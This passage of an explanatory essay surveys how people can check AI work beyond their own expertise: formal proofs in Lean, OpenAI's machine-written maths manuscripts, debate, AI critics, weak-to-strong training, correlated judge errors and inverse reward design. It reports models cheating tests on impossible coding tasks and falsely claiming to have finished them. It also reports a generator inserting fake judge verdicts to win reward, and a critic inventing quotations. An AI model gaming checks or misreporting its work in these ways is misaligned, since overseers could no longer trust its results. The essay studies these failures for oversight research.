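These problems should be easiest to avoid in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks every step, unaffected by fatigue or good prose. If the check succeeds, the proof establishes the formal statement, even if no person can follow it.

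Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant. Suppose a shopkeeper wants a proof that his business never makes a loss, and writes this as "revenue minus costs is at least zero". If he declares both amounts to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean will accept a one-line proof. Natural numbers cannot be negative, so Lean defines 3 minus 5 as 0. The proof is valid even if the business is losing money. The shopkeeper did not realise he had left open what happens when costs exceed revenue, and a Lean convention he had never heard of filled that gap.

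On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. About 42 percent of the main results have a proof in Lean, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. The two groups leave people with very different amounts of work:

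| Question | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step follow? | The computer has checked | An expert has to read the proof |
| Does the statement say what the manuscript claims? | An expert has to compare them | An expert has to read the manuscript |
| Is the result new, and does it matter? | An expert has to judge | An expert has to judge |

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen others. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), a wrong sign had ruined an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two used. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or outside experts found the error, but it was found quickly. Lean is good at catching this sort of error.

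The number of remaining errors is harder to estimate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the majority of results, which have no Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. The model's failed attempts would be especially useful because they would show how often its wrong proofs look as convincing as its correct ones.

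Few people can check such work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts related to his own specialty. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a formal proof. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those supposedly solved and could not understand the paper. The mathematician also asked ChatGPT about one of the more prominent results, which it called "a serious hallucination". A reader who cannot follow the proof cannot tell which of the two AIs is wrong.

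People can also be wrong about what a formal proof covers. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Many mathematicians thought the paper worth studying because it came with a Lean proof. Four weeks after the release, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the argument in the paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result therefore probably survives the mismatch, but the Lean proof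 did not verify the argument that people were reading.

The AI often does the translating too. When OpenAI released ten earlier results in 2026, the model wrote the Lean certificates, according to an announcement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This saves much labour, but it also means that the AI decides what a person's request means in the formal language, and then proves that it has met the request as it interpreted it.

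People make this kind of mistake without any help from AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems, which he had found listed as "open" on a website about the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, replied that "open" meant only that he did not personally know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The mistake was in how the word "open" was read, not in the proofs, and it was discovered quickly because Bloom, who had chosen the word, was there to object.

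People can also overlook a result's strengths. According to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a New Scientist report, outside researchers found in December 2026 that one of OpenAI's manuscripts solves a harder problem than the one the model was working on. The manuscript, on the limits of a simple kind of computing circuit, had been public for some time before anyone noticed.

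AIs writing software sometimes exploit a check when they have a reason to. Programmers often state what they want as a set of tests, which roughly correspond to the formal statement. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples, according to developer figures cited by Bowkis and colleagues. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they expect this to change as the work becomes harder to verify.

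Formal proof is still a useful safeguard. Lean can check a proof that nobody could judge unaided, so a specialist only has to check that the statement being proved is the intended one. The statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and a specialist can check it in an afternoon. This would help enormously with OpenAI's unpublished 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics. But people can use formal proof only if they can say exactly what they want. The owner of the fusion generator could have obtained a proof that it would produce power, but that proof would not have covered any requirement he left out.

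### Experts who can tell

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) is more encouraging about human judges, arguing that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts judged 280 runs of a research system without knowing which set-up had produced which output. The researchers counted a run as a success if the human in charge spotted a flaw and refused to approve the work, because the aim was to keep unreliable claims from going forward. That is a sensible measure of what a principal needs, but a run also counted as a success if the person in charge and all three experts overlooked a flaw. The study therefore cannot be used to detect the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

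People who have already worked on a question would probably be better judges. Suppose a team has finished a paper but not yet published it, and then judges an AI's answer to the same question. The team would know which approaches fail and what a good answer might look like, much as the housekeeper knows what soupmeat looks like because she has made soup. It could probably reject work that only looks competent, though it might still miss a subtle error in excellent work.

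Someone who gives an AI a question that nobody has studied has no experts who can judge whether the AI filled a gap wrongly. If people want to keep such experts as AI takes over more research, some people will have to keep doing research that an AI could do faster.

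## Ways to catch mistakes that people cannot see unaided

When nobody can judge an AI's work unaided, people can try to make it easier to judge. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and most methods for it use AI. Researchers usually test these methods on questions with known answers, such as maths problems, so that they can count the mistakes. A wrong guess about what the principal wanted is harder to count. The principal may reject the AI's work once she understands it, even if every statement in it is true and every step is valid.

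Suppose the manager of a hospital laboratory asks an AI to redesign how the lab handles blood samples, so that doctors get results sooner. The new process saves half an hour per sample, partly because staff throw away the leftover blood as soon as they have the first result. The old process kept it for a week, so a doctor could order another test without drawing more blood. The manager never mentioned leftovers, and the AI's 80-page proposal doesn't mention them either. Anyone could check the half-hour saving by timing the process, but to catch the problem with the leftovers, somebody has to notice the change and realise that the manager would object to it.

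### Splitting the work into parts

In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which relies on people judging a large piece of work by way of smaller ones. It goes roughly like this:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard for her and splits it into easier ones.
2. AI assistants answer these, splitting them further if necessary.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
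4. Developers train a new AI to give such combined answers directly, and it becomes the assistant in the next round.

The laboratory manager could ask whether every sample keeps its label, whether the machines can cope with the morning rush and whether the fridge is big enough. Asking these questions would probably reveal a wrong figure, but it might not reveal the problem with the leftover samples. Someone checking the fridge would find it emptier than before, which looks like an improvement, and someone checking the doctors' orders would find that the laboratory can still carry out every test. Only someone who considers both together will see that a second test now requires drawing blood again.

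Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, made a more general objection in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). He compared the problem to translation. A translator can't write down much of what she knows, and she can use this knowledge only when she reads a whole sentence in context, not fragments of it. Dai thought the same was true of understanding a request and helping the person who made it. An overseer who sees only fragments will take requests too literally, and he may not notice when they are ambiguous, since ambiguity is often invisible to someone with a shallow grasp of the language.

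Christiano had already accepted part of this. He wanted to split tasks finely for security as well as convenience, because a long and complicated input could mislead or manipulate the person reading it. In a passage that Dai quotes, he writes that "we will lose certain abilities" and proposes to keep splitting tasks anyway. He hoped the AI could recover the lost knowledge from outside sources, such as books and questions to people, as long as it had learned a safe way of using them. Dai replied that the same problem would return when the AI learned from people, because learning in large pieces risks corrupting them, while learning in small pieces leaves out what they cannot put into words.

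Giving up some ability for safety is often worthwhile, since a slower or clumsier AI may still be very useful. But the ability at risk here is filling gaps well, so the loss would matter most for the mistakes this method needs to catch. Dai's objection probably applies less to the AI now, since today's models learn language from whole documents and can read the entire proposal at once. It still applies to a person who approves the proposal based on thirty small answers.

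Combining the answers is also difficult. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that debate and methods that repeatedly split a problem into parts have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another. If thirty checks all assume that a sample is not used again after its first result, and that assumption is wrong, the manager can't rely on any of them.

### Debate before a human judge

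Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a person who knows less than either of them picks the winner. Training the systems to win gives each a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the original mathematical result, that perfect debaters could guide a judge with limited computing power to correct answers on PSPACE problems, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. This class is thought to include many problems that the judge could never solve alone. The debaters make this possible by narrowing their disagreement to a small point that the judge can check.

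The largest recent test with people is reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). It used ten pairs of true and false statements about each of ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life. About half of the 507 non-expert human judges started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each judge picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then picked again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI adviser, which defended one statement whether or not it was true.

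| What the judges had | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6 | 58.4 |
| A single adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| A debate, with groups voting by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant, but they somewhat overstate the benefit of debate. Judges who start at 41.3 percent accuracy would rise to about 50 percent if they ignored the debate and guessed at random. It is better to compare the 57.6 percent accuracy after a debate with the 48.8 percent after talking to one adviser, which still favours debate. Judges who felt surer afterwards were also right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 percent of the time. Discussing the debate with other people before giving a final answer did not help.

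Weaker AI models were less reliable judges than this might suggest. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that may be due to chance. People can also be unreliable judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) changed how one side in a detective puzzle argued, for instance by adding jargon, and people's verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side.

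All of these questions had a true answer that did not depend on the judge. In the laboratory, the question is whether the new process gives the manager what she wanted. One system argues that it does and the other that it doesn't. To bring up the leftovers, the opposing system needs to know four things:

1. **The old process kept leftover blood.** The written procedures may not mention this if staff have always just left the tubes in the fridge.
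2. **Doctors made use of it.** The evidence may be in phone calls to the laboratory that nobody recorded.
3. **The manager would mind losing it.** The opponent has to realise that people dislike needles, and that a laboratory cares about this even when it has asked only for speed.
4. **The point is worth a turn.** A system that wants to win will raise whatever it thinks will sway her, which could be the cost of new labels.

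The first two are facts about the situation, which the opponent could learn by asking the staff. The third comes from shared background. The fourth depends on how developers reward the system.

If the opponent raises the leftovers, the other system might answer that only one patient in fifty needs a second test, whereas every patient gains half an hour. The manager can easily weigh that trade-off. She would never have found the problem in 80 pages, but she recognises it as soon as the opponent points it out. Debate could help catch wrong fill-ins in this way, because the principal only has to recognise a concern, which is much easier than thinking of it.

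Now suppose that both systems are copies of one model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If the designer omitted the leftovers because it never learned in training that laboratories keep them, its copy doesn't know either. The two may argue at length about staffing, and the manager will come away more confident. The same happens if both learned, from management handbooks, that stored leftovers are waste.

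A copy is still useful if the designer knew about second tests but didn't think of them. An instruction to look for objections could then work like the broad reminder that helped Zhao and colleagues' models. Debate between copies can therefore correct some lapses of attention, but it cannot add a concern that the model lacks.

### AI critics

In a simpler arrangement, one AI does the work and another criticises it. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own answers. Researchers have since trained critics alongside the model they criticise.

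In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play two roles. It solved a hard maths problem as the generator, then argued as the critic that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct, and each role earned a reward for convincing the judge. The judge stayed fixed during training and never saw the true answers.

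Without a critic, the generator soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own verdict. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions did this. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the generator did not develop this behaviour, and its accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only a little higher, at 74.7 percent against 72.6 without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. The steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak because, in work without known answers, developers cannot see accuracy start to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

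The critic learned to point out steps that the generator had skipped, which often convinced the judge. It also learned to complain that a problem was ambiguous, for example because it didn't say whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. The judge seldom accepted this, and was probably right in school-style maths, where convention settles most such points. But in the laboratory, a question like "does the sample still matter after the first result?" would be the most valuable thing a critic could ask.

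However, the critic earned its reward by objecting. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was fine, but later it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. A critic like that might give the manager a list of sixty changes, with the leftovers at number 43, among items such as the label colour and the font on the forms. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations. They also had to limit the length of its comments, because in early trials it won nearly every time by writing at length.

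A critic can also detect a mistake but fail to convince the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues tested this by using the true answers to reward the critic for leading the judge to the right verdict. The model could learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. It is also hard to give meaningful help to people whose AI is usually right, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports experiments on this situation.

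*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Kenton and colleagues, 2026) found that a critic without special training helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition makes sense for facts. For fill-ins, though, the manager is the better judge of what she wants, while the AI is much better at comparing two 80-page procedures. A critic that only listed what a doctor or patient would notice about the change might help her a great deal, even if it could not predict which items she would mind. None of these studies tested this. Kenton and colleagues say that tasks involving value judgements may behave differently from maths.

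### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

The methods so far help a person at the moment of judging. Weak-to-strong training, which Collin Burns and colleagues studied in 2023, accepts that the supervisor will get some things wrong and hopes that the AI learns what she meant anyway:

1. A weaker supervisor, who may be a person or a smaller model, labels many examples and makes some mistakes.
2. Developers train a stronger model on these labels.
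3. Researchers check the stronger model on questions with known answers, to see if it is right where the supervisor was wrong.

This can work because the stronger model already has many useful concepts from earlier training, and the labels only have to indicate which one the supervisor has in mind. Suppose a trainee marks 1,000 past changes to laboratory procedures as acceptable or unacceptable, and gets 100 of them wrong because she is tired. Her mistakes follow no pattern, so the rule that best fits her labels may still be the one she was trying to apply. But if she wrongly approves every change that discards leftovers, because nobody told her about second tests, her mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn. It is then likely to learn that discarding leftovers is acceptable, just as the agents in CoinRun learned to run to the right.

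*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined how similar models' mistakes are and trained stronger models on weaker models' labels. The gains from this weak-to-strong training depended heavily on the two models knowing different things. This fits the example, since the stronger model can correct the trainee only if it has learned about second tests elsewhere and gives that knowledge more weight than her labels.

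The maths experiment at Google DeepMind gives some idea of what a weak supervisor can achieve, although it used verdicts on solutions rather than a fixed set of labels. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems. The generator trained on its verdicts, without a critic, reached 72.6 percent before it began to decline. A model can therefore outperform its supervisor for a while, before it learns to produce wrong answers that the supervisor accepts.

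Weak-to-strong training is the least suited of these methods to exposing an AI's wrong guess about what its supervisor meant, because it doesn't show her where the AI departed from her labels. Even if she had a list of these departures, she would have to decide whether each was a correction or an error.

### When the judges share a blind spot

Using one AI to check another's work helps little if both make the same mistakes, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that their mistakes overlap a good deal.

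Some researchers measure the overlap by asking how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth. If a panel has n judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the usual estimate is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A panel of 21 judges can count for anything from 21 independent votes, if the judges are uncorrelated, down to one, if they are perfectly correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judge set-ups that checked product labels for online shops, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families provided only two effective votes when deciding how one sentence relates to another in meaning. The panel did no better than its best member. *SLMJury* (2026) found the same pattern in small models, where the best jury of three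 was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent.

For wrong fill-ins, the important question is how often a second system notices what the first overlooked. Suppose each of them overlooks a given concern with probability p, and the correlation between their omissions is ρ. When the first has overlooked a concern, the chance that the second notices it is (1 − p) × (1 − ρ). If p is 0.2, this gives:

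| Relation between the two systems | Correlation | Omissions that the second notices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 80 |
| Different model families | 0.34 | 53 |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 38 |
| Identical omissions | 1 | 0 |

*SynthAVE* measured the two middle correlations on product labels, so they may not match those for judgments about what people care about. Models may agree more on those judgments, because they all learned from much the same human writing, or less, because developers train them differently on such matters. The table still shows why adding a second system is less reassuring than it sounds, and it gives a reason to choose one from another developer. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which different developers and designs did not ensure independent errors.

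An AI judge is most likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same one. Some also markedly overrated models from their own provider. Adding judges does not fix this, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. The problem may also be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

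Variety among AI judges seems to help when it is real. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent in panels that mixed five models and a range of personas. In single-model panels, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, though that drop may be chance. Judges in the minority on these uniform panels abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

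The most independent judge available may be someone with a different job. The nurse who draws the blood has never read a handbook on laboratory management, and she would notice within a week that the leftover blood was missing. She could not assess the whole proposal, but she could read two pages on what changes for her and her patients. This works only if someone already has experience with the process, so it can't be used when the AI is designing something that nobody has used before.

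### Teaching people what the AI knows

Another approach is to improve people's own skills to the level the work requires. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned ideas that people lack, and whether people could learn them.

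Researchers first searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were typical of its own games, absent from human ones, and learnable by another AI. For each pattern, they picked chess positions that showed it clearly and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters then solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for them, and solved new ones based on the same ideas.

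One position led to a queen sacrifice, which breaks the usual rule against giving up a strong piece for weaker ones. AlphaZero prepared it several moves earlier with a bishop move that provoked a small weakness near the opponent's king. The grandmaster had chosen a more natural bishop move, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing its purpose.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in total | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
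|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 36 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 36 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 48 | 38 | 44 |

All four improved, but these percentages come from small numbers. Each player attempted 12 or 16 puzzles per stage. The first player gained five correct answers and the fourth gained one. Together, the four went from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally difficult. There was also no comparison group, because all four players saw the calculations. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues noticed that players sometimes mentioned this move in their notes and then played something else, perhaps out of habit.

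The study is a good sign for superhuman tasks, because it suggests that people can learn some things that no person yet knows. But chess is a very favourable case, because its goal is fixed and its rules define winning the same way for AlphaZero and the grandmasters. A strange-looking move only has to work, and a player can check that by playing on. So AlphaZero never had to guess what anybody wanted, and the grandmasters learned a better way to reach a goal they already had.

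The laboratory manager could take a similar course and come to understand exactly why the new process is faster, which might help her spot the leftovers. But the course would be based on what the AI treats as important in a laboratory, and if that doesn't include leftovers, the course won't cover them. The students in the study were also among the best players in the world, while most principals start much further behind the AI.

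### Which human limits the methods address

Voudouris and colleagues identify five bottlenecks in human supervision. These were not drawn up as a way to compare the methods, but they help to show where the methods leave off:

| Bottleneck | Methods that could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgement | Debate, voting by several judges | Style can still sway a verdict |
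| Plural and contested values | None directly | A verdict hides who disagreed |
| Limited attention and throughput | Splitting the work, critics, weak-to-strong training | The person sees less of the whole |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | Debate, critics | The studies above did not test this |
| Expertise-limited verification | All of them, including teaching | Most evidence is on facts, maths and chess |

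The methods mostly aim at the last bottleneck, and the experiments are most encouraging there. Catching silent trade-offs has more to do with counterfactual reasoning, or thinking about what would have happened otherwise. The manager sees one design and would have to imagine another that is ten minutes slower and keeps the blood. An AI could easily produce that second design and show her both, but it would first have to guess that the difference was worth showing, which again depends on shared background.

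In a new domain, even a perfect critic may have no human concern to point to, because nobody has formed one yet. *Human AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight* argues that AI may become good at predicting what people want in unfamiliar cases, but is unlikely to do so in completely new ones without consulting them. A commenter disagreed, and the authors replied that the two sides were closer than they seemed. By consulting people, the AI would at least learn when they have no answer yet, which it cannot learn from a debate that must end in a winner.

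Contested values are a problem even in the laboratory. The doctors want faster results, some patients would wait ten minutes longer to avoid a second needle, and the manager has to stay within a budget. Once somebody has pointed out the leftovers, they all know enough to judge the proposal, but they may still disagree. A debate leaves the decision to whoever happens to be the judge. A vote weighted by confidence, which worked best on Carro and colleagues' factual questions, would give the most weight to the people who are surest.

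## What an AI can do when it cannot infer what was wanted

An AI that notices it cannot tell what its principal wants can look for more evidence, ask her, or act so that a wrong guess does little harm. Researchers developed much of the theory with simulated robots in small grid-like rooms, before today's language models existed. These examples are simple enough to show exactly where the evidence is not enough to infer what the principal wants.

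### Treating a goal as evidence

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot to reach a target quickly without crossing grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a goal that rewards reaching the target and penalises each square of grass. If the robot then meets lava and follows her goal literally, it will drive into the lava because the goal contains no penalty for it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, used this example to argue that a robot should treat a written goal as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the setting she had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write goals that lead to good behaviour in that setting. In symbols,

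P(g | w, M) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here g is the goal Alice wrote, w is what she really wants, and M is the setting she was designing for. V is how much she would really value the robot's behaviour if it pursued g in M, and β is how good she is at writing goals. The robot then works backwards from the goal to the wish:

P(w | g, M) ∝ P(g | w, M) × P(w)

where P(w) is how likely each wish seemed before she wrote anything.

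Suppose that a square of grass is worth either −1 or +1 to Alice and a square of lava either −6 or 0, and that the robot starts with no idea which. She can write either a penalty for grass or a reward for it. In her setting, the penalty makes the robot avoid the grass and the reward makes it cross two squares. If β is 1 and she dislikes grass, she writes the penalty with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If she likes grass, the probability is only 0.12. She writes the penalty, and the robot updates its beliefs:

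| Possible wish | Probability before | Chance that she writes a grass penalty | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass is worth −1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Grass is worth +1 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Lava is worth −6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lava is worth 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Her goal is good evidence about grass but no evidence about lava, because her setting had no lava. The robot is in the same position as the AI that couldn't tell satisfaction from health in the hospital records, except that the robot can identify what it is uncertain about.

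The AI still has to choose a route. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, the direct route takes three steps, one of them on lava, and a detour over dirt takes seven.

| Route | Value if lava is worth −6 | Value if lava is worth 0 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −9 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| Detour | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |

A robot that picks the route with the best average outcome crosses the lava, even though its calculation includes the chance that this is a mistake, while one that compares worst cases takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the more cautious kind of planner, and in simple simulated worlds it reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed during training began to disagree, and the robot went to the target that both recognised. The planner also worked in a harder version where the robot had only raw measurements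 of each square and no category for lava. It did worse when Alice's goal relied on a classifier that first sorted every square into grass, dirt or target, because this extra step made it harder to infer what she wanted and how uncertain to be about it.

The method works only if the robot's list of possible wishes includes something close to the true one. In the first version of the method, every wish also had to be a weighted sum of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxed this, requiring only that a program can hold and approximately update beliefs about the possible wishes. But somebody still has to supply the list, and in a novel domain it may omit the concern that matters because nobody has formed that concern yet.

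### Looking at what people have already arranged

A robot can also learn what people want from its surroundings. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) points out that people have usually been living in a place before a robot arrives, so the place already reflects much of what they want. If a vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, its owner has probably been walking around it to avoid breaking it.

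Their algorithm imagines everything Alice might have done before the robot arrived, and asks which wishes would make the present state most likely:

P(s | θ) = the sum of P(h | θ) over every history h that ends in s

Here s is the state the robot finds, and θ is what Alice cares about. The robot picks the θ that makes s most probable.

Suppose that a fragile vase stands on Alice's shortest way to the door. If she didn't care about vases, there would be a 90 percent chance that she had broken it by now. If she did care, she would never have broken it. The robot finds the vase intact, which is ten times as likely if she cares. If the robot began undecided, it should now be about 91 percent sure that she does. If the vase instead stood in a corner where she never goes, it would be intact whether or not she cared, so the robot would remain undecided.

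Shah and colleagues ran both cases and some others, and compared their method with two that simply discourage change. One penalised any departure from how things were when the robot arrived. The other penalised actions that made other states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Test | Penalise any change | Penalise lost options | Infer wishes from the state |
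|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Spare a toy train that moves by itself | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples, given only a half-filled basket as a clue | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Replace the train's battery without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase that Alice never goes near | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

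Only the inference method could discover that Alice wanted something changed. In the last test, however, the method gave almost no weight to the vase, and the robot walked over it. The method fails there because the robot knows where Alice started. If the robot doesn't know, it also considers routes on which she might have broken the vase, so the intact vase is again evidence that she wanted to keep it whole.

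These robots knew exactly how their small worlds worked and which features might matter. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and simulated the past backwards from the present state. It concludes that information from the present state cannot fully replace other guidance about what people want.

A novel domain resembles the corner with the vase. Before anyone could build a simulated grandfather, families had no reason to arrange anything that would show how they wanted one to behave. The letters they kept from their real grandfather are related evidence, but they mostly show how the family treats letters.

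Superhuman tasks cause a different problem. Alice could have broken the vase, so finding it intact is evidence that she likes it that way. If nobody could have changed something, its present condition is no evidence that people like it. For example, an AI that overlooked this might conclude that people want to keep every disease they have never been able to cure.

### When a goal leaves something out

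Nobody mentioned the lava or the vase. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when a goal with such omissions eventually does more harm than good. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and would always like more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The AI's goal covers only some of the attributes, and the AI pursues it without limit.

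One of their examples is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's interactions (B), the variety of posts (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Well-being and variety are hard to measure, so the designers tell the AI to maximise A + B. Suppose the site starts with plenty of C and D, and that nothing can fall below zero:

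| A and B, each | C and D, each | The AI's goal | The true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.0 | 3.7 | 12.0 | 19.5 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI improves the site at first, which is part of the danger, because its principal sees the improvement and has no reason to stop it. After the second row, each further gain on the goal does more harm than good.

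Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources for something in its goal. This isn't always a disaster. The loss in the table stops at 14.1 because no attribute can go below zero. For the AI to push the true value below any level u, however low, two things must hold:

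- The set of states that are both possible and worth at least u, written {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}, is compact for every u. Here C(s) is the resource limit and U(s) the true value. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The compactness condition is plausible if each additional unit of an attribute matters less relative to the resources it requires as people get more of that attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a precise version of this assumption is enough for the condition to hold, given further assumptions about how values and resource use add up.

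They also analyse two remedies. If the AI keeps every attribute omitted from its goal exactly as it was, any gain on that goal is a real gain. But the AI would then have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can check regularly and rewrite the goal or switch the AI off. This alone guarantees nothing, because the AI could do enormous damage to an omitted attribute before her first check. In that worst case, her best choice is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing.

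Regular intervention works better if the AI never wastes resources. The person can then keep pointing it at whatever she values most for the resources it takes, and each short stretch of work is sure to help. She has to check in often enough that the AI makes only small changes in between. At least in the model, combining her interventions with protection for everything outside the current goal eventually leads to the best possible state.

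These remedies rely on a person who can see the state of the world and knows what she cares about in it. She may not notice that variety has collapsed in a superhuman task, or know whether such a collapse matters in a novel domain.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) discusses Sven Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only goals that omit something. A goal might instead cover everything but weigh it too simply. Cross and colleagues show that this can also go badly. If an AI running a restaurant cares about both the number of meals and customers' enjoyment, but weighs them differently from the owner, it may serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice enjoyment completely.

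Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, an AI's values can match a person's almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible outcome. They take the person's values and add a narrow spike at the state she likes least, so that the AI likes it most. They acknowledge that such a spike is unnatural and that they have shown only that these values exist, not that training is likely to produce them. The theorem is a reason not to treat a very accurate test as a guarantee, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

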